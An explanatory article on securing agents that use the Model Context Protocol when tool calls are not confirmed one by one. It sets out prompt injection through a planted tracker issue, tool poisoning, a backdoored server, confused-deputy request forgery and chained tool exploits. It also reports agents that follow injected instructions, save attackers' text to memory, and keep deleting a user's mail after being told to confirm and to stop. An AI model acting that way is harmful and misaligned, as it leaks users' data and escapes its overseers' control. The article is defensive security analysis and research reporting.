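# Security of tool protocols for AI agents when calls are not confirmed one by one

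## What is a tool protocol, and when is a person asked to confirm?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or changing a database entry. The model itself only produces text, so to act it names a tool, which is a function that another program offers and runs. A tool protocol is a common set of messages that lets an application built around a model learn which tools a service offers, ask for one to run and receive the answer. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its maintainers recommend that a person be able to refuse any tool call, but many agents now run most calls without asking. The security of such an agent depends on whatever other checks happen after the model chooses a tool and before the call takes effect.

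A model without tools can only suggest steps, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the e-mail. The user has to carry them out and, as Granados put it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), becomes its hands. The model also can't see the result of each step, so it guesses. Before MCP, developers addressed this by writing a separate connector for each link between an application and a service. If ten applications each need to reach fifty services, that can mean 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the same messages once, for a total of 60 implementations. This saves work only on the format of the exchange. Decisions about permission stay with the systems on either side, according to AI Engineer's developer guide *Model Context Protocol*.

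Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and VS Code had adopted it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic's own directory had just over 75 connectors at the time of the donation, according to its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), and more than 950 servers seven months later, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

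### The path of one tool call

A tool call involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model and controls which tool calls are sent. The client is the part of the host that uses the protocol to communicate with one server, so a host connected to five servers contains five clients. The server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. It may run on the user's computer or somewhere on the internet.

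In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, while each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see other servers. The host is also responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. This division protects privacy, but it gives a server little information for judging requests. For example, a server that receives a request for a file cannot tell from the request whether the user wanted the file or a stranger's text led the model to request it.

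*Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that governs tool calls, illustrates the messages with a weather service. One call runs as follows, with the host's part added.

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server answers with its tools, giving each a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Here there is one tool, `get_weather`, and it needs one argument, a location.
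2. The host puts the descriptions into the model's context, the body of text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The user asks about New York. The model responds by selecting `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.
3. The host decides whether the call may go ahead. If it may, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.
4. The server runs the tool and returns a result, in this case 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that text to the context, and the model either answers the user or selects another tool.

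A confirmation prompt, which is a request for the user to approve or reject a tool call, belongs in step 3. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat many times for a single user request, and each round adds more outside text to the context. This text includes tool descriptions, results and error messages. Clients are supposed to pass a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

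A server can also request confirmation itself. Instead of a result, it returns a request for input; the client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers presented the release candidate of the current specification, they gave the example of a server that asks "Delete 3 files?" before deleting them. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the final version, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase describes plans to ask for confirmation of the cost of a new project, or of a query that would delete data. This is useful when a server's operators know which of its operations are dangerous, but it covers only that server's calls and works only with clients that support such requests.

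### What the specification requires of the host

The current specification, released on July 28, 2026, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on the user's request and other context. Developers may present tools to users through any interface they like. The specification warns that, for safety and security, a person who can refuse tool calls SHOULD always be involved. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can reach, show a visible sign when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts for operations.

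The capitalized words have specific meanings. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined them for internet standards documents, and many technical standards use them. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may have valid reasons to set aside in particular circumstances, after understanding and carefully weighing the full implications. A host that never asks its user anything can therefore still conform to MCP if its developers had valid reasons and weighed the implications, and the definition doesn't require them to explain their reasoning to anyone.

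Bradner restricts imperative words such as MUST to cases where they are needed for systems to work together, or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm. A call that deletes or leaks a company's files seems to fit the second case. But Bradner also warns against using the words to force one method on developers when systems can work together without it. Under this guidance, the maintainers could have written that users MUST be able to refuse a call, but the warning would count against requiring any particular dialogue box. If the ability to refuse were a MUST, an agent that works through the night with nobody watching would break an absolute requirement.

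A host might meet the recommendation that a person be able to deny a call by providing a stop button or a list of forbidden tools, without asking before every call. According to the Model Context Protocol page on tools, clients also SHOULD prompt for confirmation on "sensitive operations" and SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before the call goes out, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. The page gives no test for which operations count as sensitive, so each host's developers have to decide. The protocol is stricter about some much smaller matters. For example, a client that repeats a call with extra input a server requested MUST give the new request a different identification number.

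In the previous revision, the page on tools, Model Context Protocol (2025), already used SHOULD for confirmation, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the wording on confirmation among the July 2026 amendments. That revision's overview page, in the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), contains the stricter-sounding sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the "must" is in lower case, and on that page the requirement words have their special force "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". The sentence is therefore best read as a statement of principle that the formal requirements do not back up.

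The overview page also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The message format shows why, since a `tools/call` request carries the tool's name, its arguments, the protocol version and some facts about the client, but has no field for whether a person approved the call. Adding one would help little, because the server would still have to trust the host to fill it in, and a careless or dishonest host could do so falsely.

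### From asking every time to never asking

Practice varies widely, even within a single product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a host that lets users choose between permission modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the strictest arrangement, a default under which every file change and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system) needed the user's approval. An older copy of Anthropic's documentation describes a milder one, in which Claude Code asks the first time it uses each tool. Remembering an approval avoids many later questions, but the user gives it after seeing one call, and it then covers later calls with different arguments.

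The table follows the current documentation from Anthropic.

| Mode in Claude Code | Calls that run without a question | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folder, commands that only read | The host asks the user |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The host asks the user |
| dontAsk | The same as Manual, plus whatever the user approved in advance | The host refuses them |
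| Auto | Reading files, most edits in the working folder, whatever narrow rules allow | A second model allows or blocks most of them |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | The host asks about or refuses a short list of actions |

Users can add permission rules to these modes to allow a kind of call, deny it, or require the user to confirm it. The host program, not the model, applies these rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits. A rule that denies a call applies even in bypassPermissions mode.

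Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode on several subscription plans, and an October update extended that default to most of the company's other Claude apps on three of those plans. Terminal and VS Code sessions of Claude Code now start in auto mode by default on every plan. If a user of a recent version changes no settings, a model reviews the calls, whereas a year earlier the same user would have been answering permission prompts. Anthropic cautions that the mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety".

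The stricter Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Runs that a developer launches from a script without choosing a mode also start in Manual mode. In those runs, the host refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to grant it. MCP lets developers of hosts other than Claude Code make different choices.

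### An agent with four tools

Suppose a software company gives an agent four tools from two servers. The first server supplies one tool that reads the company's public issue tracker, a website where anyone can report a fault in the software, and another that posts replies there. The second supplies one tool that reads the company's private documents and another that writes to them. An employee asks the agent to write a summary of the open issues in a private document.

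The job needs two of the four tools, one to read the tracker and one to write a single document. If there are 40 open issues and the agent fetches them one at a time, it makes 41 calls. A host that requires approval for every call prompts the employee 41 times. A host that saves the first approval of each tool prompts twice, and a host with no checks never prompts.

Now suppose that an attacker filed one of the 40 issues and planted an instruction in it, telling the agent to copy private company text into a public reply. When the agent fetches the issue, the instruction enters the model's context alongside the employee's request. The model may treat the instruction as part of the report it has to summarise, or it may follow it. Prompt injection is text in content the agent reads that the model follows as if it were the user's instruction. The attacker needs no password or access to the company's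 systems, since anyone can file an issue.

If the model follows the instructions in the issue, it makes two further kinds of call, reading a private document and posting to the tracker. A host that asks for confirmation every time would show both to the employee, among the other 41. A host that remembers approvals would show each one only if the employee had not already approved that tool for an earlier, legitimate task. Neither server receives anything suspicious. The document server gets a properly formed request for a document the agent is allowed to read, and the tracker server gets a properly formed reply from an account that is allowed to post. Only the host handles both calls and the issue that prompted them.

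## What can go wrong when tool calls run automatically?

The planted issue in the company's tracker is only one way an unattended agent can do damage, and a safeguard that stops it may not stop the others. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 threats to systems that use MCP, sorted by component: the host with its clients, the model, the server, outside data stores, and the server that grants access rights. This order suits the engineers who maintain each part, but someone choosing safeguards also needs to know what caused the harmful call. A filter for suspicious text can't stop a dishonest program, and a model can still misread its task after every program has been checked.

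### Five causes of harm

In the tracker example, the cause is prompt injection in a tool result. The weakness appears wherever outsiders can add to what an agent reads. Sasi Levi of the security company Noma found it in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, according to TechFinitive's *GeminiJack zero-click vulnerability exposes dangerous underbelly of the AI revolution*. An outsider could share a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would fetch it when an employee later searched for the same subject. The attacker could then steal company information without the employee doing anything but search. AI News (2026) reported that Google researchers found similar instructions on the open web when they scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. These pages are evidence that people have attempted attacks, but not that any agent obeyed the instructions.

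Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's own description or schema. Since the model reads the descriptions before it starts the user's request, a poisoned one can influence every request in the session. The model doesn't have to call the poisoned tool, because the description can direct it to misuse a tool from a legitimate server. The user usually sees no link between the two. The attacker has to either persuade the user to connect a server or alter one the user already trusts. Such a change would be easy to miss among the many updates vendors make. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and 931 of them changed within six weeks, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions in these updates.

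A malicious or compromised server has no need to fool the model. It receives the arguments of every call the agent sends it, and its code can copy them, return false results or do something quite different from what the tool's name suggests. CloudSEK, a security company, names a package called postmark-mcp as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use. It came to light in September 2025 and contained a backdoor, a hidden function that works against the people who install the program. Whether its users saw confirmation prompts depended on their hosts. A prompt would have been little use against the backdoor, because it shows what the client is about to send, and the hidden function runs in the server after the user has approved. (OX Security's broader claim, in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, that MCP itself lets attackers run commands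 on servers belongs to a dispute about how hosts start local programs.)

A server that isn't malicious can also misuse the rights it holds for the user. Many servers have an access token for the user's account, or run inside a company's network where they can reach machines that outsiders can't. If the server's code doesn't check what a request is for, an attacker who steers the agent can use those rights. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

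An agent can do damage without an attacker, either by overreaching, which means going beyond what the user asked for, or by making an honest mistake about which file or account the user meant. The Model Context Protocol maintainers give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent selects a deletion tool, and the client lists the files before any are deleted. A confirmation prompt is most useful in a case like this, because the user knows which files matter, the prompt names them, and nobody has tried to disguise the request.

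Some cases fall between these causes. Willison (2026), a developer, wrote in August about an exploit against a coding agent, and a reader objected that it wasn't prompt injection because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website involved. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings lead it into the harmful action. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security made a similar point to CyberScoop about a different flaw, where an attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that its actions looked legitimate from within them. A filter that searches for planted commands would find little in either case.

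In the company's agent, with its two servers and four tools, the five causes could look like this.

| Cause | Possible harm to the company | What a confirmation prompt could show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a result | An issue leads the agent to post private text on the tracker | The outgoing reply, among dozens of routine questions |
| Tool poisoning | A description on the tracker server leads the agent to read private documents | The request for the document, without the description that prompted it |
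| Malicious server | The document server copies what it handles to an outsider | An ordinary request |
| Misused rights | The tracker server contacts an internal machine for a stranger | The arguments the client sends, and not the machine the server contacts |
| Overreach or mistake | The agent overwrites last month's summary | The name of the document it is about to change |

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

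In 2025, the developer Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three capabilities that together make data theft possible: the agent can read private data, it takes in content that an attacker may have written, and it can send information to the outside. The theft depends on all three because the attacker needs something to steal, a way to give the model instructions, and a way to get the data out. An agent with all three is exposed because language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an e-mail.

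The company's tool for reading the issue tracker brings in untrusted content, the one for reading documents gives access to private data, and the one for posting replies can send data out. The tool for writing documents adds none of the three as long as only employees can read them. Only two of the 16 possible subsets of the four tools contain the whole trifecta: all four tools, and all except the one that writes documents. If customers can read some of the documents, writing to those can also send data out, and the number rises to three. The employee's summary needed only two of the tools, but the host gave the agent every tool the two servers offered.

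Reviewing the tools individually would not have revealed this. Reading a public tracker is harmless, employees read company documents all day, and customers expect replies to their issues. The MCP maintainers therefore describe the risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server", where a session is a stretch of work in which the model keeps one context and can call one set of tools. Their example is a tool for searching e-mail, whose safety depends on what else the agent can do. They also recall a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. A tool that can run any code can both read private files and send them away, so the attack needed only untrusted text, which the calendar entry supplied.

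MCP makes such combinations easy to assemble, since users routinely connect servers from several suppliers. No supplier knows the whole set, and the set may change after the user has approved it. During PromptArmor's study, Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data, which none of the original eight could do. A host that stores approvals by tool name does not record the combination of tools, which matters more.

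Some agents keep notes about the user between conversations, so an attack in one session can affect later ones. The Next Web describes an experiment in which researchers sent an agent e-mails from an account they controlled. In more than half of the cases, the agent saved the sender's instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user. A later session then starts with the attacker's text already in it, even if the agent reads nothing from outside during that session. To detect whether untrusted content has entered a session, a host has to count memory as a possible source.

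The trifecta covers data theft but not other damage. An agent that can only read the tracker and write documents can't leak the company's documents, but a planted issue could still make it overwrite one. The agent could also overwrite one by mistake.

### What a secure agent would have to ensure

Where nobody confirms individual calls, the remaining checks have to meet four requirements.

1. Private data reaches only permitted readers.
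2. Untrusted text cannot choose consequential actions, which are actions that send data out, spend money or change something people rely on.
3. Every action stays within the user's grant, meaning the task the user set and the rights the user gave for it.
4. People can trace each action to its cause and undo it.

Untrusted text still has to influence some of the agent's work. For example, a summary of 40 issues is useful only if its content comes from those issues. Under the second requirement, the agent may use sentences from an issue in the summary, but the issue's text must not affect which document the agent changes or who receives a message.

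An agent can meet some of these requirements and fail others. If a planted issue makes it overwrite a release plan, no private data has leaked, but an outsider has chosen a consequential action. If it overwrites the plan because it misunderstood the employee, it has gone beyond the grant without any outsider being involved. Tracing and undoing actions can still help when the other protections fail, but both have limits. The company can delete a public reply that contains a secret, but people who have read it will still know the secret. Records also need protection from the agent. In the case that CyberScoop covered, an attacker could prompt the model to delete e-mails and other evidence of what it had done, so a log that the agent can edit would not satisfy the fourth requirement.

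Some safeguards offer a guarantee that rests on assumptions an engineer can check. For example, if the host removes the reply-posting tool while the agent writes its summary, no issue can make the agent post a private document on the tracker, however an attacker words the issue. This holds only if the host refuses calls to the removed tool, neither server has another way to send text out, and outsiders can't read the document that the agent writes.

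A low measured attack rate is weaker evidence, because it means only that few of the attacks tried against a particular system succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.4%, that gives about 33% for 100 attempts and 87% for 500. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that resists one wording may resist it every time, so an attacker who keeps repeating it may do worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from failures may do better. The same caution applies to rates measured against automatic reviewers. The MCP maintainers advise client developers to keep their "actual safety guarantees in deterministic controls", which apply a fixed rule whatever the model produces.

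### How often models follow poisoned tools

The 0.4% figure comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) and was the lowest among the 18 models tested. The two researchers, who work at the software company Dynatrace, ran their tests in July 2026 and presented them that November. They wanted to know whether resistance to tool poisoning comes from the model or from the framework, the ready-made code developers use to build a host. Earlier tests had mostly counted the harmful calls a model produced, without checking whether the calls ran.

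Each test connected an agent to a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server whose tools carried the attack. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's working folder, gave the agent a harmless task, and then examined its tool calls and the log of a web server that stood in for the attacker's. Of the 45 attack scenarios, 26 hid instructions in tool descriptions, and the rest used schemas, tool results and similar channels. The tests covered 9,720 combinations across 12 frameworks, counting a direct connection to a model as one. Excluding errors and combinations that couldn't run left 9,215, and the attack succeeded in 2,113 of them (22.9%).

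Shaikh and Montaruli counted several outcomes as successful attacks. In 255 cases the secret reached the attacker's web server, and in 487 the agent contacted that server without delivering the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent sent a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the web server. The complete theft therefore happened in fewer than 3% of the scored combinations, but the danger is greater than this figure suggests. In 1,067 cases the call went to a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded it in this experiment. A real attacker could have used whatever the call contained.

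The model made far more difference than anything else.

| Model | Successful attacks / scored combinations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Nine of the frameworks fell between 23.4% and 26.1%. Two did better, though neither contained a defence against poisoned descriptions. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not allow two tools with the same name, which happened to block scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. The researchers also read the code and found that every framework passes descriptions to the model without checking their content.

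Huang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their own tests, that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They tried four types of tool poisoning on seven finished products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and the same model gave different results in different products. Five of the seven did no static validation of the tool information they received from servers. The two findings can both be true, because a finished product adds instructions, dialogues and checks that a bare framework lacks. But Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every product except Gemini CLI, so their tests can show that the choice of client matters, but not that it matters more than the choice of model.

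The low rates for the newest Claude models are encouraging, but they need some qualification. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, so a model may have met similar attacks in training. Each test was a single request, so long conversations remain largely unexamined. And in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

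The researchers built a simple filter that checks tool descriptions for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios but also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name for legitimate reasons. It missed attacks that arrived in tool results or read like a statement of company policy.

The researchers sent five reports on related weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework documents MCP servers as trusted, and LangChain replied that a library for passing information along is the wrong place to validate it. In a reply about tools whose definitions change after approval, the maintainers of MCP's software kit named "host-side review of tool calls" as the protection. When a host runs calls automatically, nobody does that review. Even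 when a person does, the review is incomplete. Agno, one of the frameworks, can ask the user before a tool runs, but Shaikh and Montaruli observe that such a question "verifies the action, not its provenance", so the user learns what the agent wants to do but not whose text suggested it.

### What the tools allow once a call arrives

After persuading the model, an attacker still needs the server to do something harmful. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this second step in *Agent Smith in Action*. Between April and July 2025, they collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools from GitHub and four online directories. They assumed that the servers were honest and that the attacker could only call the tools on offer.

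The program SCAN-MCP first finds the code behind each tool. It then uses a language model to propose ways that outside input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or sending a file. It looks for these paths within single tools and across chains of up to four tools on the same server, where one tool leaves a file or setting that another relies on. Fixed rules discard proposals that don't fit together, and the model drafts a test for each of the rest. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains.

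These reports are not confirmed flaws. To find out how many were real, the researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them on an isolated machine. They reproduced 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains, for a total of 124 (83%). The confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of these 19 chains, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, the harmful effect never appeared, which shows that it came from the combination of tools.

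One of the servers had a tool meant to block dangerous commands, but it checked only the wording of a command, not the contents of any file the command would run. The restriction could be bypassed by using the server's file-writing tool to put dangerous commands in a file and then running that file. In a widely used server for controlling a web browser, ordinary tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading could together send a private file to an attacker's website. The vendor at first considered this outside the project's security scope, but changed how the server handles uploads about two weeks later. If the host had required confirmation for every call, only the upload prompt would have named the private file, and a user who had approved uploads earlier might not have seen that prompt.

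The count is both too high and too low. The researchers could not confirm roughly one report in six in the sample, in some cases only because they lacked an account or a service needed for the test. Several reports may also describe the same defect. The program also misses real flaws. When the researchers switched off its filters, they confirmed 44 more in the same sample, but had 369 additional reports to check. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of the chain reports, but none of the 20 chain reports that the researchers tested came from such servers. SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within a single server, so these figures exclude the combinations that users create by connecting several servers, as with the company's agent, which reads a document through one server and posts it through another.

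### Three disclosures from 2026

The tracker example closely resembles flaws found in real products. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit through one malicious issue on GitHub, a site where developers share code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026), the possible harm included running the attacker's code and stealing credentials. The flaws affected automated workflows, where nobody is present to answer a confirmation prompt. A person who read each call might have noticed a command unrelated to the issue, but requiring that review would defeat the purpose of the automation. All three vendors released mitigations.

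Earlier findings show how little the public may hear of such flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how a developer assigned an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, which then followed instructions hidden in the issue. By assigning the issue, the developer approved the task, but this gave no protection against text the developer couldn't see. Anthropic paid a $100 reward for a related finding and GitHub paid $500. Google also paid for a report, and none of the three companies published an advisory at the time.

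Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, had a confirmation prompt that users could turn off. Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that any other browser extension could imitate a user's click to start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, and so make it read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar. The assistant didn't check whether the click was genuine. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high under the default settings and critical in the "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. The difference suggests that the prompt helped, since a user who is asked about a task they never started has a good reason to refuse. But the high rating under the default settings suggests that Manifold didn't consider the prompt an adequate defence. Manifold had told Anthropic about the flaw in May, and according to The Next Web, it still worked eight releases later.

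A confirmation prompt would have helped least with server-side request forgery, a flaw found in the servers of several unrelated organisations. The server accepts all or part of an address from the agent and contacts it without checking where it leads, so whoever steers the agent can reach machines inside the organisation's network. This is another case of the confused deputy, because the attacker uses the server's network access. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the flaw after reports from one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026).

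Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, a server that connects agents to databases and other data sources, followed redirects without checking the new destination, according to OSV's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-14540*. The argument that triggers this could come from an attacker or from malicious text that the model has read. Any confirmation prompt would have come from the host that a customer connected to the Toolbox, and it would have shown the argument as the client sent it. The redirect happened later, inside the server, where the user couldn't see it. Google's fix lets the server restrict which network addresses it will contact.

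JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code would keep making this mistake. Five fixes support the prediction, but they all come from one person looking for one kind of flaw, so they don't show how common it is. Broader counts are rougher. According to CloudSEK, the security company BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and judged 36.7% vulnerable. Of the unconfirmed reports from Zha and colleagues, 3,067 concern request forgery. Mohiuddin also reported flaws in five MCP servers of the US federal government, one of which handles veterans' claims. Those findings were still open when Stanciuc's article appeared in October.

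## Does confirming every call protect the user?

The main argument for confirming each call is that the user knows what the task was. In the tracker example, the employee would know that the task never involved a public reply. An automatic reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each tool call in place of the user, has to infer the task from the conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses that the company examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

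A confirmation prompt also comes before the call takes effect, so refusing the call can prevent irreversible harm, such as sending a private document to a stranger. The host has to enforce the pause, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

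Finally, an organisation can hold the person who approved a call responsible for it. This gives people a reason to read carefully, but it is only fair if they could understand what they approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 46% of whom worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs. The European Union's AI Act requires people to keep meaningful control over high-risk AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) argues that such rules assume people can do this but don't examine what it involves in practice.

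All three advantages depend on users reading the prompts. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve without reading after many confirmation prompts. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the code editor Cursor, say that people stop reading carefully after many prompts, and Anthropic gives the same reason for asking less often. Cursor and Anthropic both offer an automatic reviewer as the alternative, so their claims alone are weak evidence. Experiments and usage records show more about what people do.

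### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one confirmation prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code judged the same commands.

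The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the reviewer allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
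| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A host that ran a command only if both the tester and the reviewer allowed it would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), which is 800 more than with confirmation alone and six more than with the reviewer alone. To stop those six, the host would have had to ask the tester before every call.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) explains that two parallel checks fail only when both miss the same hazard. If their errors are independent, the chance of failure is the product of the two miss rates. A person who catches 80% of hazards and a model that catches 60% would together miss 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The same calculation for Anthropic's experiment gives 0.864 × 0.110, or 9.5%, which is about 100 commands. The actual number was 110, because testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer also blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed.

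Protection also depends on whether the user can overrule the reviewer. In some designs, the reviewer passes a suspicious call to the user, who can approve it. If the testers had treated such calls as they treated the others, only the 137 commands (13.0% of the total) that both they and the reviewer blocked would have stayed blocked. People might read more carefully if they knew that a reviewer had objected, but this experiment did not test that.

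Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so tiredness from that session can't be the whole explanation. Some may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, and others may not have understood what the command would do.

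If attention declines with each question, asking more questions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire, without testing human subjects. In that model, the safest policy sends only some actions to a person. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose a user catches 17% of dangerous calls in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, and a session has 200 calls, with three dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the host asks about every call, the user stops 0.24 dangerous calls per session on average. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, and these include two of the three dangerous ones, the user stops 0.34. Asking fewer questions stops more dangerous calls in this example, but most of them still run either way.

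Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default. With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way, so the set-up is a bigger concern. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may look harder than they did. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual.

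The experiment also measured only the share of dangerous commands blocked, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked. The danger in the test commands was also clear. The tracker reply would be harder to judge, because posting a reply is an ordinary action and only its contents are wrong.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automatic review. Unlike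 the experiment, this comparison covers actions with real consequences, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Those who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for ordinary use.

### Approval rates in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, it reported 97%. These rates alone don't prove that people approve without reading. If only 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfectly careful user will approve the other 97%. The rate could also have risen because agents proposed fewer bad actions.

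The same users who almost never refuse a command reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Part of the difference must come from taste, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But a plan also describes what the agent intends to do, which is easier to compare with the task than a line of code is.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without confirmation. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62%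 of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have no check on the agent's calls.

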